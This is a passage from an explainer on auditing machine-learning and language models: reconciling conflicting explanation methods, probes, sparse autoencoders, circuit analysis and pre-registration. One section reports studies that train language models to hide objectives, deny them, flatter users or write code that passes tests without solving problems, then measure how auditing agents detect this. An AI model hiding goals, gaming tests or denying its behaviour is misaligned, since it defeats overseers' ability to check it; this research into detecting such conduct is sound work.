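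Whatever the threshold, the report should show the range of scores as well as the verdict. As shares of each method's total, Alice's income scored between 0.30 and 0.40, her years in work between 0.32 and 0.60, and her debt between 0.10 and 0.28. Both methods rank debt last but disagree on the order of the other two. The result is a partial order, like those Laberge and colleagues derive by comparing many models instead of methods. The true value can lie outside the range, as it did when the scores were 1, 2 and 3 and the truth was 0, so the range is not a confidence interval.

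Readers also need to know how many cases went unanswered. Suppose a bank explains 60 of 100 refusals, and direct tests confirm 57 of the explanations. It can truthfully say that 95% of its explanations were right, but it has correctly explained only 57 of the 100 refusals. A stricter threshold could raise the first figure while lowering the second. The bank should also count unanswered cases separately for men and women, in case the rule leaves one group without explanations much more often.

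### Combine, report separately or abstain

Sarpong and Commey would call a disagreement real only if it survives checks like the five described earlier. What an analyst should do depends on what those checks and the trials show:

| What the checks show | What to do | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The methods answer different questions | Report separately | Each result with its question |
| One method varies between random seeds | Combine the runs by averaging | The average, the spread and the number of runs |
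| One method did clearly better in trials on known answers | Use that method alone | Its result, the trial results and the other methods' output |
| Several sound methods name the same features in different orders | Combine the lists | The shared features, without an order |
| Several sound methods give a feature opposite signs | Abstain on its direction and test it directly | The conflict and the result of the test |
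| Some methods are near-copies | Combine them first and count them as one | The groups and the reason for them |
| No method passed the trials, or no result reached the threshold | Abstain | The number of unanswered cases |

The top row applies to Bob's findings about Alice. Averaging his two attributions could have hidden the role of gender. His counterfactual answered a different question, so it belonged in the report as a separate result.

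A bank that declines to rank the features in Alice's application must still explain why it refused her if the law requires it to give the principal reasons. It can rerun the model after changing her income and years in work, separately and together, and tell her which changes would have reversed the decision.

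## Using several tools to audit a language model

Suppose the bank replaces its credit model with a language model, which reads each application as text and answers "accept" or "refuse". An auditor can still test for reliance on gender by changing "Ms" to "Mr" and running the model again. She can also examine the model's activations with probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits, change the activations and see what happens, or ask the model for its reasons. The results may seem to conflict when they support different claims: that the activations contain information about gender, that the model uses this information, or that changing it would change the answer.

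### Present, used, or able to change the answer

Suppose that one activation, $g$, is 1 for men and 0 for women, that another, $c$, holds the applicant's credit points, and that the model accepts anyone with a score of at least 5, where

$$s = c + \max(0,\ g - 1)$$

A probe can predict gender from $g$ without error. But the last term is zero for both men and women, so setting $g$ to zero for everyone changes no decision. The auditor could also try steering, which means pushing activations in a chosen direction to see how the output changes. If she sets $g$ to 4, every applicant gains 3 points and some refusals become acceptances. All three results are correct. The model contains information about gender but doesn't use it. Steering changes decisions because it makes the last term nonzero, which no real application does.

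Activation patching avoids artificial values by copying activations from one real run into another. Copying a man's $g$ into Alice's run would change nothing here, correctly indicating that the network doesn't use $g$. Removal and patching, like deletion tests on inputs, can still miss a dependence if the network stores gender in two places and needs only one of them.

Experiments on models that process speech show that a model can represent information without fully using it. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) tested four models on tone of voice. Probes could read it from a late layer, but the models' answers reflected only part of it. Steering along the direction that separates, for example, happy from sad recordings changed the answers, and so did patching in activations from another recording. The models could therefore use tone of voice but gave it too little weight.

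*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) found a much weaker link between what probes can read and what affects a model's answers. Probes could read emotional information that the model's final step doesn't use directly. In one model, replacing that information with information from another recording moved the answers towards that recording by only 0.01, while replacing the information that the final step does use directly moved them by up to 0.50. An auditor with only probe results could not have told the two kinds of information apart.

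A probe's success can also have more than one explanation. If a probe can predict a story's next events from a model's activations, the model may be planning those events, or, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out, that information may simply help with the current prediction.

### What a probe's accuracy is worth

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned the property from its training examples instead of finding it in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a control task. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they give every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 possible tags at random, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus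 its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it also memorises random tags well enough to get almost 93% of words right. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

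Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a conclusion. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). An analyst could defend either layer as the place where the model represents grammar, and so should name the criterion in the specification.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word a single tag, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the control task is pure memorisation, so a probe that scores low on it may still have learned the real task in some other way.

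One response is to design a control that tests for the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

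Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present. To test whether the model uses that information, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes it from the activations and checks whether the model's predictions change. It found that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the information for its main task.

Removal needs a control as well, because any damage to the activations might change the output. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared an older removal method with two more precise ones. In two of three cases, removing random directions had a larger effect than removing the property with the older method. This did not happen with the more precise methods. An auditor who removes gender information should therefore also remove random directions and report both effects.

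### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers usually have a language model do it. The model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short description. To score the description, researchers give a language model new texts with some words marked, and it uses the description to judge whether the feature is active on those words.

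Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a further control, they gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. Without this change, each word keeps its own code, as in the random BERT network, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

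The features did differ. Those in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The gap in scores was also larger for small models. Heap and colleagues stress that their result shows only that a high average score isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained networks, not that they learn nothing. An auditor who cites such a score should also give the score for a randomised copy of the network.

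In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of a sparse autoencoder at random values and trained only the rest. The frozen versions did almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing a model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). One of the three frozen versions let each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, so learning may explain some of its success.

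Their other experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. Audits often look for rare features, such as a response to one kind of applicant. So an auditor who finds no gender feature can't conclude that the model has none.

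### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts that a model uses, probes built on their features should work better than ordinary probes, at least when data are scarce or messy. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they tried five ordinary kinds of probe on validation data, kept the best one, and scored it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with probes built on autoencoder features added to the choices. With plenty of data, one of the added probes did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With few examples or unbalanced classes, adding these probes did not improve the average score either.

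Separate test data protect this comparison from selection, but the choice of baseline matters just as much. An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues let these probes use features from the whole text instead of only its last word, the share of tasks on which they outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last word. When they could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

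Other studies have found autoencoder features useful for classification. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that these findings need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in which features they select, how they combine them across a text, and which baseline they use. It warns against attributing the conflicting results to any one of these differences. Kantamneni and colleagues present their work as one data point, not a conclusive judgment on sparse autoencoders.

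### Feature labels and top examples

People often decide what a neuron or feature means by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show how this goes wrong. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket or case. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a clear and convincing label for the neuron that didn't fit the other two.

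To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Two people agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets, so the patterns were real. However, they also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in the activations, which nobody would expect to mean anything. Across four collections of text, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

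According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, the illusion arises mainly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations and each collection covers only a narrow range of language. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, but in a different way in each collection. Some directions do seem to have a stable meaning. Within single collections, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

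An analyst with several collections can choose the one that gives the neatest label, and her readers can't tell. She can guard against this by writing the label from one collection and testing it on others. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues examined a feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. On French translations it scored 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

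Automatic labels can be wrong too. One feature separated Italian places from others with a score of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature separated ChatGPT text from human text with a score of 0.82, apparently because it responded to full stops. In that dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. An auditor who called it an "AI-writing feature" would have mistaken this quirk of the data for a concept in the model.

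### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Researchers often search for a circuit by activation patching. They run the model on a prompt it answers correctly and on an altered prompt it gets wrong. They then copy one component's activations from the first run into the second and measure how much this restores the correct answer.

The choice of measure can change which component looks more important. Suppose that on one altered prompt, the right answer has log-odds of −6, and patching component A raises them to −1. On another altered prompt, the log-odds are −1, and patching component B raises them to 2. Patching A raises the log-odds more (by 5, against 3 for B), but patching B raises the probability more (by 0.61, against 0.27 for A). *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists the measure and the altered prompts among the choices that can change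 a result. It also describes two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. Wu and colleagues later found that both studies were partly right but had used methods that made them impossible to compare directly.

Many circuits can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could run every possible part of it by itself. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the units' activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in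 total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places. A researcher who tested only one would have found a perfect fit and had no reason to look for another.

The total of 45,543 overstates how many really different explanations there are, because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. But when the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one reading, and choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the readings to one.

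Large language models may have fewer valid explanations, because they have to do many things at once. In the small networks, the number of explanations fell as the researchers increased the number of tasks, up to four. But a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy results may not apply to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

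They also note that an explanation may not need to be unique if the purpose is only to predict or control the model. An auditor can test directly whether a circuit lets her block a bad behaviour. She needs more evidence to claim that the model produces the behaviour through that circuit.

### When any algorithm fits

A stricter test compares the network with an algorithm step by step. The researcher picks an intermediate step of the algorithm and trains an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into a form where one part stands for that step. She then swaps this part between two runs, translates the result back into activations, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

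Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some map gives a perfect score. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is endless; that every layer retains enough information to identify the input; that every layer can lead to any output; and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers. Because each layer's activations still identify the input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the required answer itself and pass it on.

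The researchers also tested Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should answer "Juana". With a complicated map, the random models still matched the proposed algorithm perfectly. With a linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the models came close to a perfect score only once they had learned the task.

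The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't guarantee that researchers will find it from limited data. For one algorithm on a simpler task, even the complicated maps did no better than about 50%. The learned map for the mango task also failed when the names in the test sentences didn't appear in the training sentences. Testing the map on new inputs is therefore a useful check on such a result, as is training the same kind of map on a randomised network. Restricting the map to linear functions prevents the trivial result, but the conclusion then depends on assuming that the model stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the map and recommend deciding case by case.

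### Asking the model

A model's explanation of its own answer shows only what it reports when asked. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) disturbed the activations of OLMo models while they read one sentence in a short list, then tested whether the models could identify that sentence. A linear probe could find the right sentence even when the model named the wrong one. These results are compatible, because the model can report incorrectly even when the information is in its activations.

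The disturbances were artificial, so the experiment may reveal little about how models report on ordinary computations. The researchers also disclose that they chose their main setting after seeing results for a range of settings. Recording a plan in advance would have avoided this, but the disclosure lets readers discount the result.

### Audits of models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can test a whole audit, not just a single method, by planting a known answer in the model. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not to admit it, and then had four teams of investigators look for it. Three teams succeeded. But an investigator who has learned the answer can't repeat the test, and four teams are too few to compare tools.

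Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents that described it, and then trained the models in two ways not to confess. That made 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs:

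| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
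| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without this helper, the agent often failed to take advantage of the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

The five tools that read or change activations, including sparse autoencoders and steering, did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. The researchers had refined their tools on twelve models, all with the weaker training, and the results seem to include those models, which may explain part of the gain.

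Additional evidence sometimes distracted the agent. With Petri's transcripts, it detected a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it detected a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. When the agent read the transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often, and many of its questions were about ideas from the transcripts. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because it caused models to produce false reports of faults, which the agent then pursued.

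In other cases the agent had the right evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. For example, one model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features about input and output formats in programming contests, which pointed towards this behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Reporting only this case would make sparse autoencoders look very effective, although they brought little benefit on any type of model overall. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about 0.8% of such comparisons, but 56 comparisons with the same odds would include at least one such gap about 35% of the time. The effect was probably real, since the autoencoder's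 features did concern AI regulation and three other tools found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. But this was also one of the models on which the researchers had refined their tools. Sheshadri and colleagues give the overall results alongside the case, so readers can judge it.

The success rates don't show how trustworthy an agent's findings would be in a real audit. A run succeeds even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong, and an auditor who didn't know the right answer would have to test all ten. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that emerge in normal training, because narrow training leaves clear traces in the activations. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also much weaker than current models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that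 more capable agents may need less help with their tools.

### Weighing mixed results

Counting how many tools point the same way is a poor way to combine them, because some results would be likely whether or not the claim is true. Suppose that a probe can read gender from the activations with probability 0.95 if the bank's model uses gender, and 0.80 if it doesn't, since most applications reveal gender somewhere. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Suppose also that removing gender changes decisions with probability 0.80 if the model uses it and 0.05 if it doesn't, which gives a ratio of 16. For an auditor who starts at 50%:

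| Evidence | Belief that the model uses gender |
|---|---|
| One successful probe | 54% |
| Four successful probes, if independent | 67% |
| Removal changes decisions | 94% |
| One successful probe, but removal changes nothing | 20% |

Four probes together are much weaker evidence than one removal test, and probes on neighbouring layers are hardly independent. The results in the bottom row are consistent with each other, and are what one would expect from a model that contains information about gender but does not use it.

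The same reasoning applies to other combinations:

| Results | Claim they support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe beats its control task and the same probe on randomised networks | Training made the information easier to read | Whether the model uses it |
| Removal changes the output more than removing random directions does | The model uses the information on these inputs | What it does with the information |
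| Steering works, but removal and patching change nothing | Artificial activations can move the output | Whether ordinary inputs ever do so |
| A feature's label holds on several collections of text | The feature tracks that concept | Whether the feature affects the output |
| A circuit reproduces the behaviour on new inputs | This part of the network is sufficient | Whether another circuit explains it equally well |
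| The probe fails, but changing only the gender in the text changes the decision | The model uses gender | Where in the network it does so |
| The model denies a behaviour that repeated tests bring out | The model has the behaviour | Why it denies it |

When tools disagree about whether a behaviour exists, auditors should rely on tests of the model's output. In the AuditBench case about AI regulation, the agent used the sparse autoencoder's features to choose what to look for, then confirmed the behaviour by prompting the model. Similarly, if a sparse autoencoder shows a feature for maternity leave in Alice's application, the bank's auditor can add and remove mentions of leave in a few hundred applications and count how many decisions change. If none do, she should still report both the feature and the test result.

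## Fixing the analysis in advance and reporting all of it

Many of the safeguards described so far work only if the analyst makes her choices before she sees the results, but readers can't tell when she made them. With pre-registration, researchers record their question, methods and decision rules in a dated plan before they see the results, so anyone can later compare the plan with the report.

### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

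Medicine adopted this practice first. According to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and in 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors began considering trials for publication only if they had been registered in advance. A registered trial has to name its primary outcome, which is the result that will be used to judge the treatment.

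*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which had registered in advance, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which registered before publication, two did. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so researchers could have reported almost half of them as successes if they had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results.

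This before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration caused the change. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so tougher comparison treatments don't explain it, but approvals of new heart drugs were also declining from about 1998. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before the registry opened, so many probably registered after they had started.

The evidence from psychology is mixed. Some journals offer registered reports. Before anyone collects data, reviewers assess the plan and the journal commits to publishing the study. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison in which 44% of registered reports supported their hypothesis, against 96% of ordinary papers. It also cites *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, which found a median effect (measured as a correlation) of 0.16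 in pre-registered publications and 0.36 in others. Neither comparison matched studies by topic. When van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar ones, the pre-registered studies had larger samples but did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects.

The matched comparison left out registered reports. A plan may therefore change results mainly when somebody reviews it and publication doesn't depend on the outcome. Alternatively, researchers may use registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

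### How often researchers depart from their plans

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* combined 89 articles, nearly all about medical research. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies differed from their registration or protocol on at least one primary outcome, and 50% to 75% on at least one secondary outcome. These figures include changes that researchers disclosed, because most of the articles didn't separate those from undisclosed changes.

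Disclosure is the more important question. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined it in 27 early pre-registered studies from one psychology journal. Two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that they didn't fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, 28% followed the plan or disclosed every departure, but that was only four papers.

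Reviewers rarely notice when an article departs from its pre-registered plan. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026) found that more than two-thirds of pre-registered articles in sports science reported hypotheses that were not in the plan. It also cites a study of 201 pre-registered articles in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the pre-registration. An audit should therefore name someone to compare the report with the plan.

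### Plans for machine learning and interpretability

Machine-learning researchers guard against fooling themselves by holding back test data and using it once, at the end. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that this isn't enough, because researchers can still adjust the problem until the result looks good. Their example is predicting how often people will share a social-media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts do. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tried both could publish the first as a success and never mention the second.

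One plan for fixing an analysis in advance has two phases. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the models they will compare against. After choosing a model but before testing it, they record its settings and seeds, any changes to the earlier answers, and whether they have already looked at the test data. Six doctoral students tried the procedure in 90-minute sessions. Five saw clear value in it, but several needed reminders to commit to one option. When asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, three described going back to the test data, which would undermine the result unless they reported it.

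Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a similar plan for behavioural experiments on language models. The plan must include the exact model version and the full text of every prompt, and researchers must disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Vaccaro argues that being able to rerun an experiment in 30 seconds for a dollar makes registration more necessary rather than pointless, because researchers can easily search for a good result. Explanation methods are often just as cheap to rerun, so they carry the same risk.

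Proposals for interpretability are less specific. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists pre-registration among the reforms that followed psychology's replication crisis and says interpretability can now build its own safeguards. Lan and colleagues want researchers to guard against cherry-picking by testing on random or complete sets of cases and reporting failures. They rely on shared guidelines and continuous review by the research community to achieve this.

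A few interpretability studies have begun to register their predictions in advance. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, fixed the data split, the layers to test and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark, before computing any result on the held-out data. It reports every outcome, including the failed predictions. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, lists each registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. It also registered a condition that would refute each of seven groups of predictions, and two of those conditions occurred.

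These are research papers, not audits. A single search of the preprint server arXiv found no interpretability audit with a public pre-registration, but it may have missed one.

The term "pre-registered" also covers records of very different strength. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), it means dated files in the researchers' own project repository, as the paper discloses. Readers have to trust those dates, because the repository's owner can change them. Claesen and colleagues compared studies only with plans that were permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public, easy to identify and stored by a third party. An audit's plan should meet the same conditions, though publication may have to wait until the audit is over.

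### The protocol

For an audit of explanations, the steps are:

1. **Explore on pilot cases.** Divide the cases at random and lock most of them away. Try any method or setting on the pilot cases, and keep a log of everything tried.
2. **Write the plan.** Fix the question and what would count as each answer. Then fix the methods, settings, references and seeds, the sample of cases, the measure of disagreement, the rule for combining results and the threshold for abstaining.
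3. **Rehearse.** Run the finished code on a model trained on shuffled decisions. This exposes bugs without revealing the answer.
4. **Timestamp the plan with a third party.** If the company under audit could adapt its model to the plan, keep the plan sealed until the audit is over.
5. **Run the plan once on the locked cases.**
6. **Report every planned result and every departure.** Label anything else as exploratory.

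*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a language-model study from outside interpretability, shows how to commit to an analysis plan in advance. Its researchers filed the plan under embargo with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. They also recorded a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. Under their rule, a recorded departure from the plan made every claim in the study "descriptive only".

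A milder rule is to report the result both with and without any departure from the plan. One of the psychology studies that Claesen and colleagues examined excluded four participants for a reason not in its plan. It disclosed the exclusion and reported that including them would not have changed any result.

Whoever explored the pilot cases will usually favour one explanation by the end, so someone else should run the plan. This also tests whether the plan is complete. If the second person has to ask which reference to use for SHAP, the plan has a gap that they should fill before anyone opens the locked cases.

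Some steps need human judgement, such as deciding whether a heatmap highlights the lungs or a label fits a feature. The people making these judgements should not know which method or network produced each explanation. A colleague can replace the names with codes, mix in explanations of randomised networks, and reveal the codes only when the scores are final. If the scorers find 30% of the explanations of randomised networks convincing, the auditor knows how easily her methods produce convincing but false explanations.

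### Correcting for many tests

Suppose that an auditor uses six methods to test whether a trained network relies on each of four features, and compares every score with the scores of randomised networks. That makes 24 tests. If there is nothing to find and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one reaches the usual 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} = 0.71$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/24 = 0.0021$. The probability of at least one false finding among the 24 is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

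But with 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, so no result could pass, however strong. The number of networks $B$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{B+1} \le \frac{0.05}{24}, \quad \text{so} \quad B \ge 479$$

Even then, a result fails if a single random network matches the trained one. To tolerate one match, she needs 959. The number depends on how many tests she plans:

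| Design | Tests | Threshold | Random networks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method, one feature | 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| One method, four features | 4 | 0.0125 | 79 |
| Six methods, four features | 24 | 0.0021 | 479 |
| Ten methods tried, six reported | 40 | 0.00125 | 799 |

The bottom row includes the four methods that the auditor tried and dropped, because they also gave her chances to find something. The top row shows why a plan should name one main test. She can still run the others, but the answer to her question doesn't depend on them.

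The Holm correction, which *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) registered for some of its follow-up analyses, is less strict than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Any result that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm, but Holm's first step uses the same threshold, so the auditor would still need 479 networks.

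A correction based on maximum scores works with 100 random networks if she uses the same ones for all 24 tests. She expresses every score in standard deviations from the average of all 101 networks on that test. For each random network, she keeps the highest of its 24 scores, and she compares the trained network's scores with these 100 maximums. A score above all of them has a p-value of 0.0099, which already accounts for the 24 tests, so it passes the 5% threshold. This correction is also less strict when several methods are nearly the same, because near-copies hardly raise the maximums.

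### A plan for one audit question

These corrections limit false alarms, but a result that fails to reach significance is not evidence that the model is free of the problem. A plan therefore has to state separately what would count as "no". Suppose that a bank's credit model doesn't receive applicants' gender, and an auditor asks whether it relies on a proxy, a feature that partly reveals gender. In her pilot applications, the fields for career breaks and part-time work predicted gender best. She could register this plan:

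| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Do the career-break and part-time fields together decide at least 2% of applications? |
| Reason for these fields | Both were at least 20 percentage points more common among women in 3,000 pilot applications |
| Model | The version in use on the day of registration, identified by its hash |
| Cases | 2,000 complete applications, drawn at random from those nobody on the team has examined. The random seed is a lottery number drawn after registration |
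| Main test | Run each application with both fields set to "no", then with both set to "yes", and leave the rest unchanged. Count the applications that get different decisions |
| Control | Run the same code on a made-up model that refuses everyone with a career break. All 2,000 decisions must change |
| "Yes" | 53 or more decisions change |
| "No" | 27 or fewer decisions change |
| "Undecided" | 28 to 52 decisions change, or the control fails |
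| Secondary analysis | SHAP and LIME for every application whose decision changes. SHAP uses accepted pilot applicants as its reference, and LIME averages 25 runs with seeds 1 to 25 |
| Disagreement measure | Feature agreement on the top three features |
| Combination and abstention | Name a field as a main reason only if both methods list it in their top three. Otherwise report that the methods don't agree |
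| Staff | The auditor writes the plan, a colleague runs it, and a third person compares the report with it |

The cut-offs follow from the 2% margin. If the true share were exactly 2%, 40 of the 2,000 decisions would change on average, and in about 95% of samples the count would fall within

$$40 \pm 1.96\sqrt{2000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} = 40 \pm 12.3$$

A count outside this range is strong evidence that the true share is above or below 2%. If 30 decisions change, the observed share is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1% to 2.1%. Because this interval includes 2%, the planned answer is "undecided", though the auditor may be tempted to report "no".

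The audit can return "no" only if the sample is large enough. If the true share is 1%, this plan returns "no" about 95% of the time. With 500 applications, the same rule would require three or fewer changes and would return "no" only about a quarter of the time. A bank that wanted to avoid a "yes" could ask for a small sample, which would make almost any result "undecided".

Under this plan, "no" means that fewer than 2% of decisions change, not that none do. If 20 decisions change, these two fields decided 20 applications, and the auditor has to report them. One could object that any reliance on a proxy is too much, so a single changed decision should count as "yes". The bank and the auditor should settle that part of the specification before the test.

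A "yes" wouldn't prove that the bank acted wrongly, because part-time work may help to predict repayment. Other proxies, such as occupation, would still be possible after a "no". Some of the altered applications will also be unusual, such as one from a part-time worker with a high full-time salary, and the model's predictions for those may be erratic.

The auditor may want a second sample if the answer is "undecided". Vaccaro allows plans with several stages if the rules for the later stages are in the plan from the start. The cut-offs would have to be stricter, because looking at the data twice gives two chances of a wrong answer.

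### Running every reasonable specification

Registering an analysis plan prevents researchers from selecting results after seeing them, but the plan may still contain arbitrary choices, such as the baseline for SHAP. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable combination of these choices and report the whole distribution of results.

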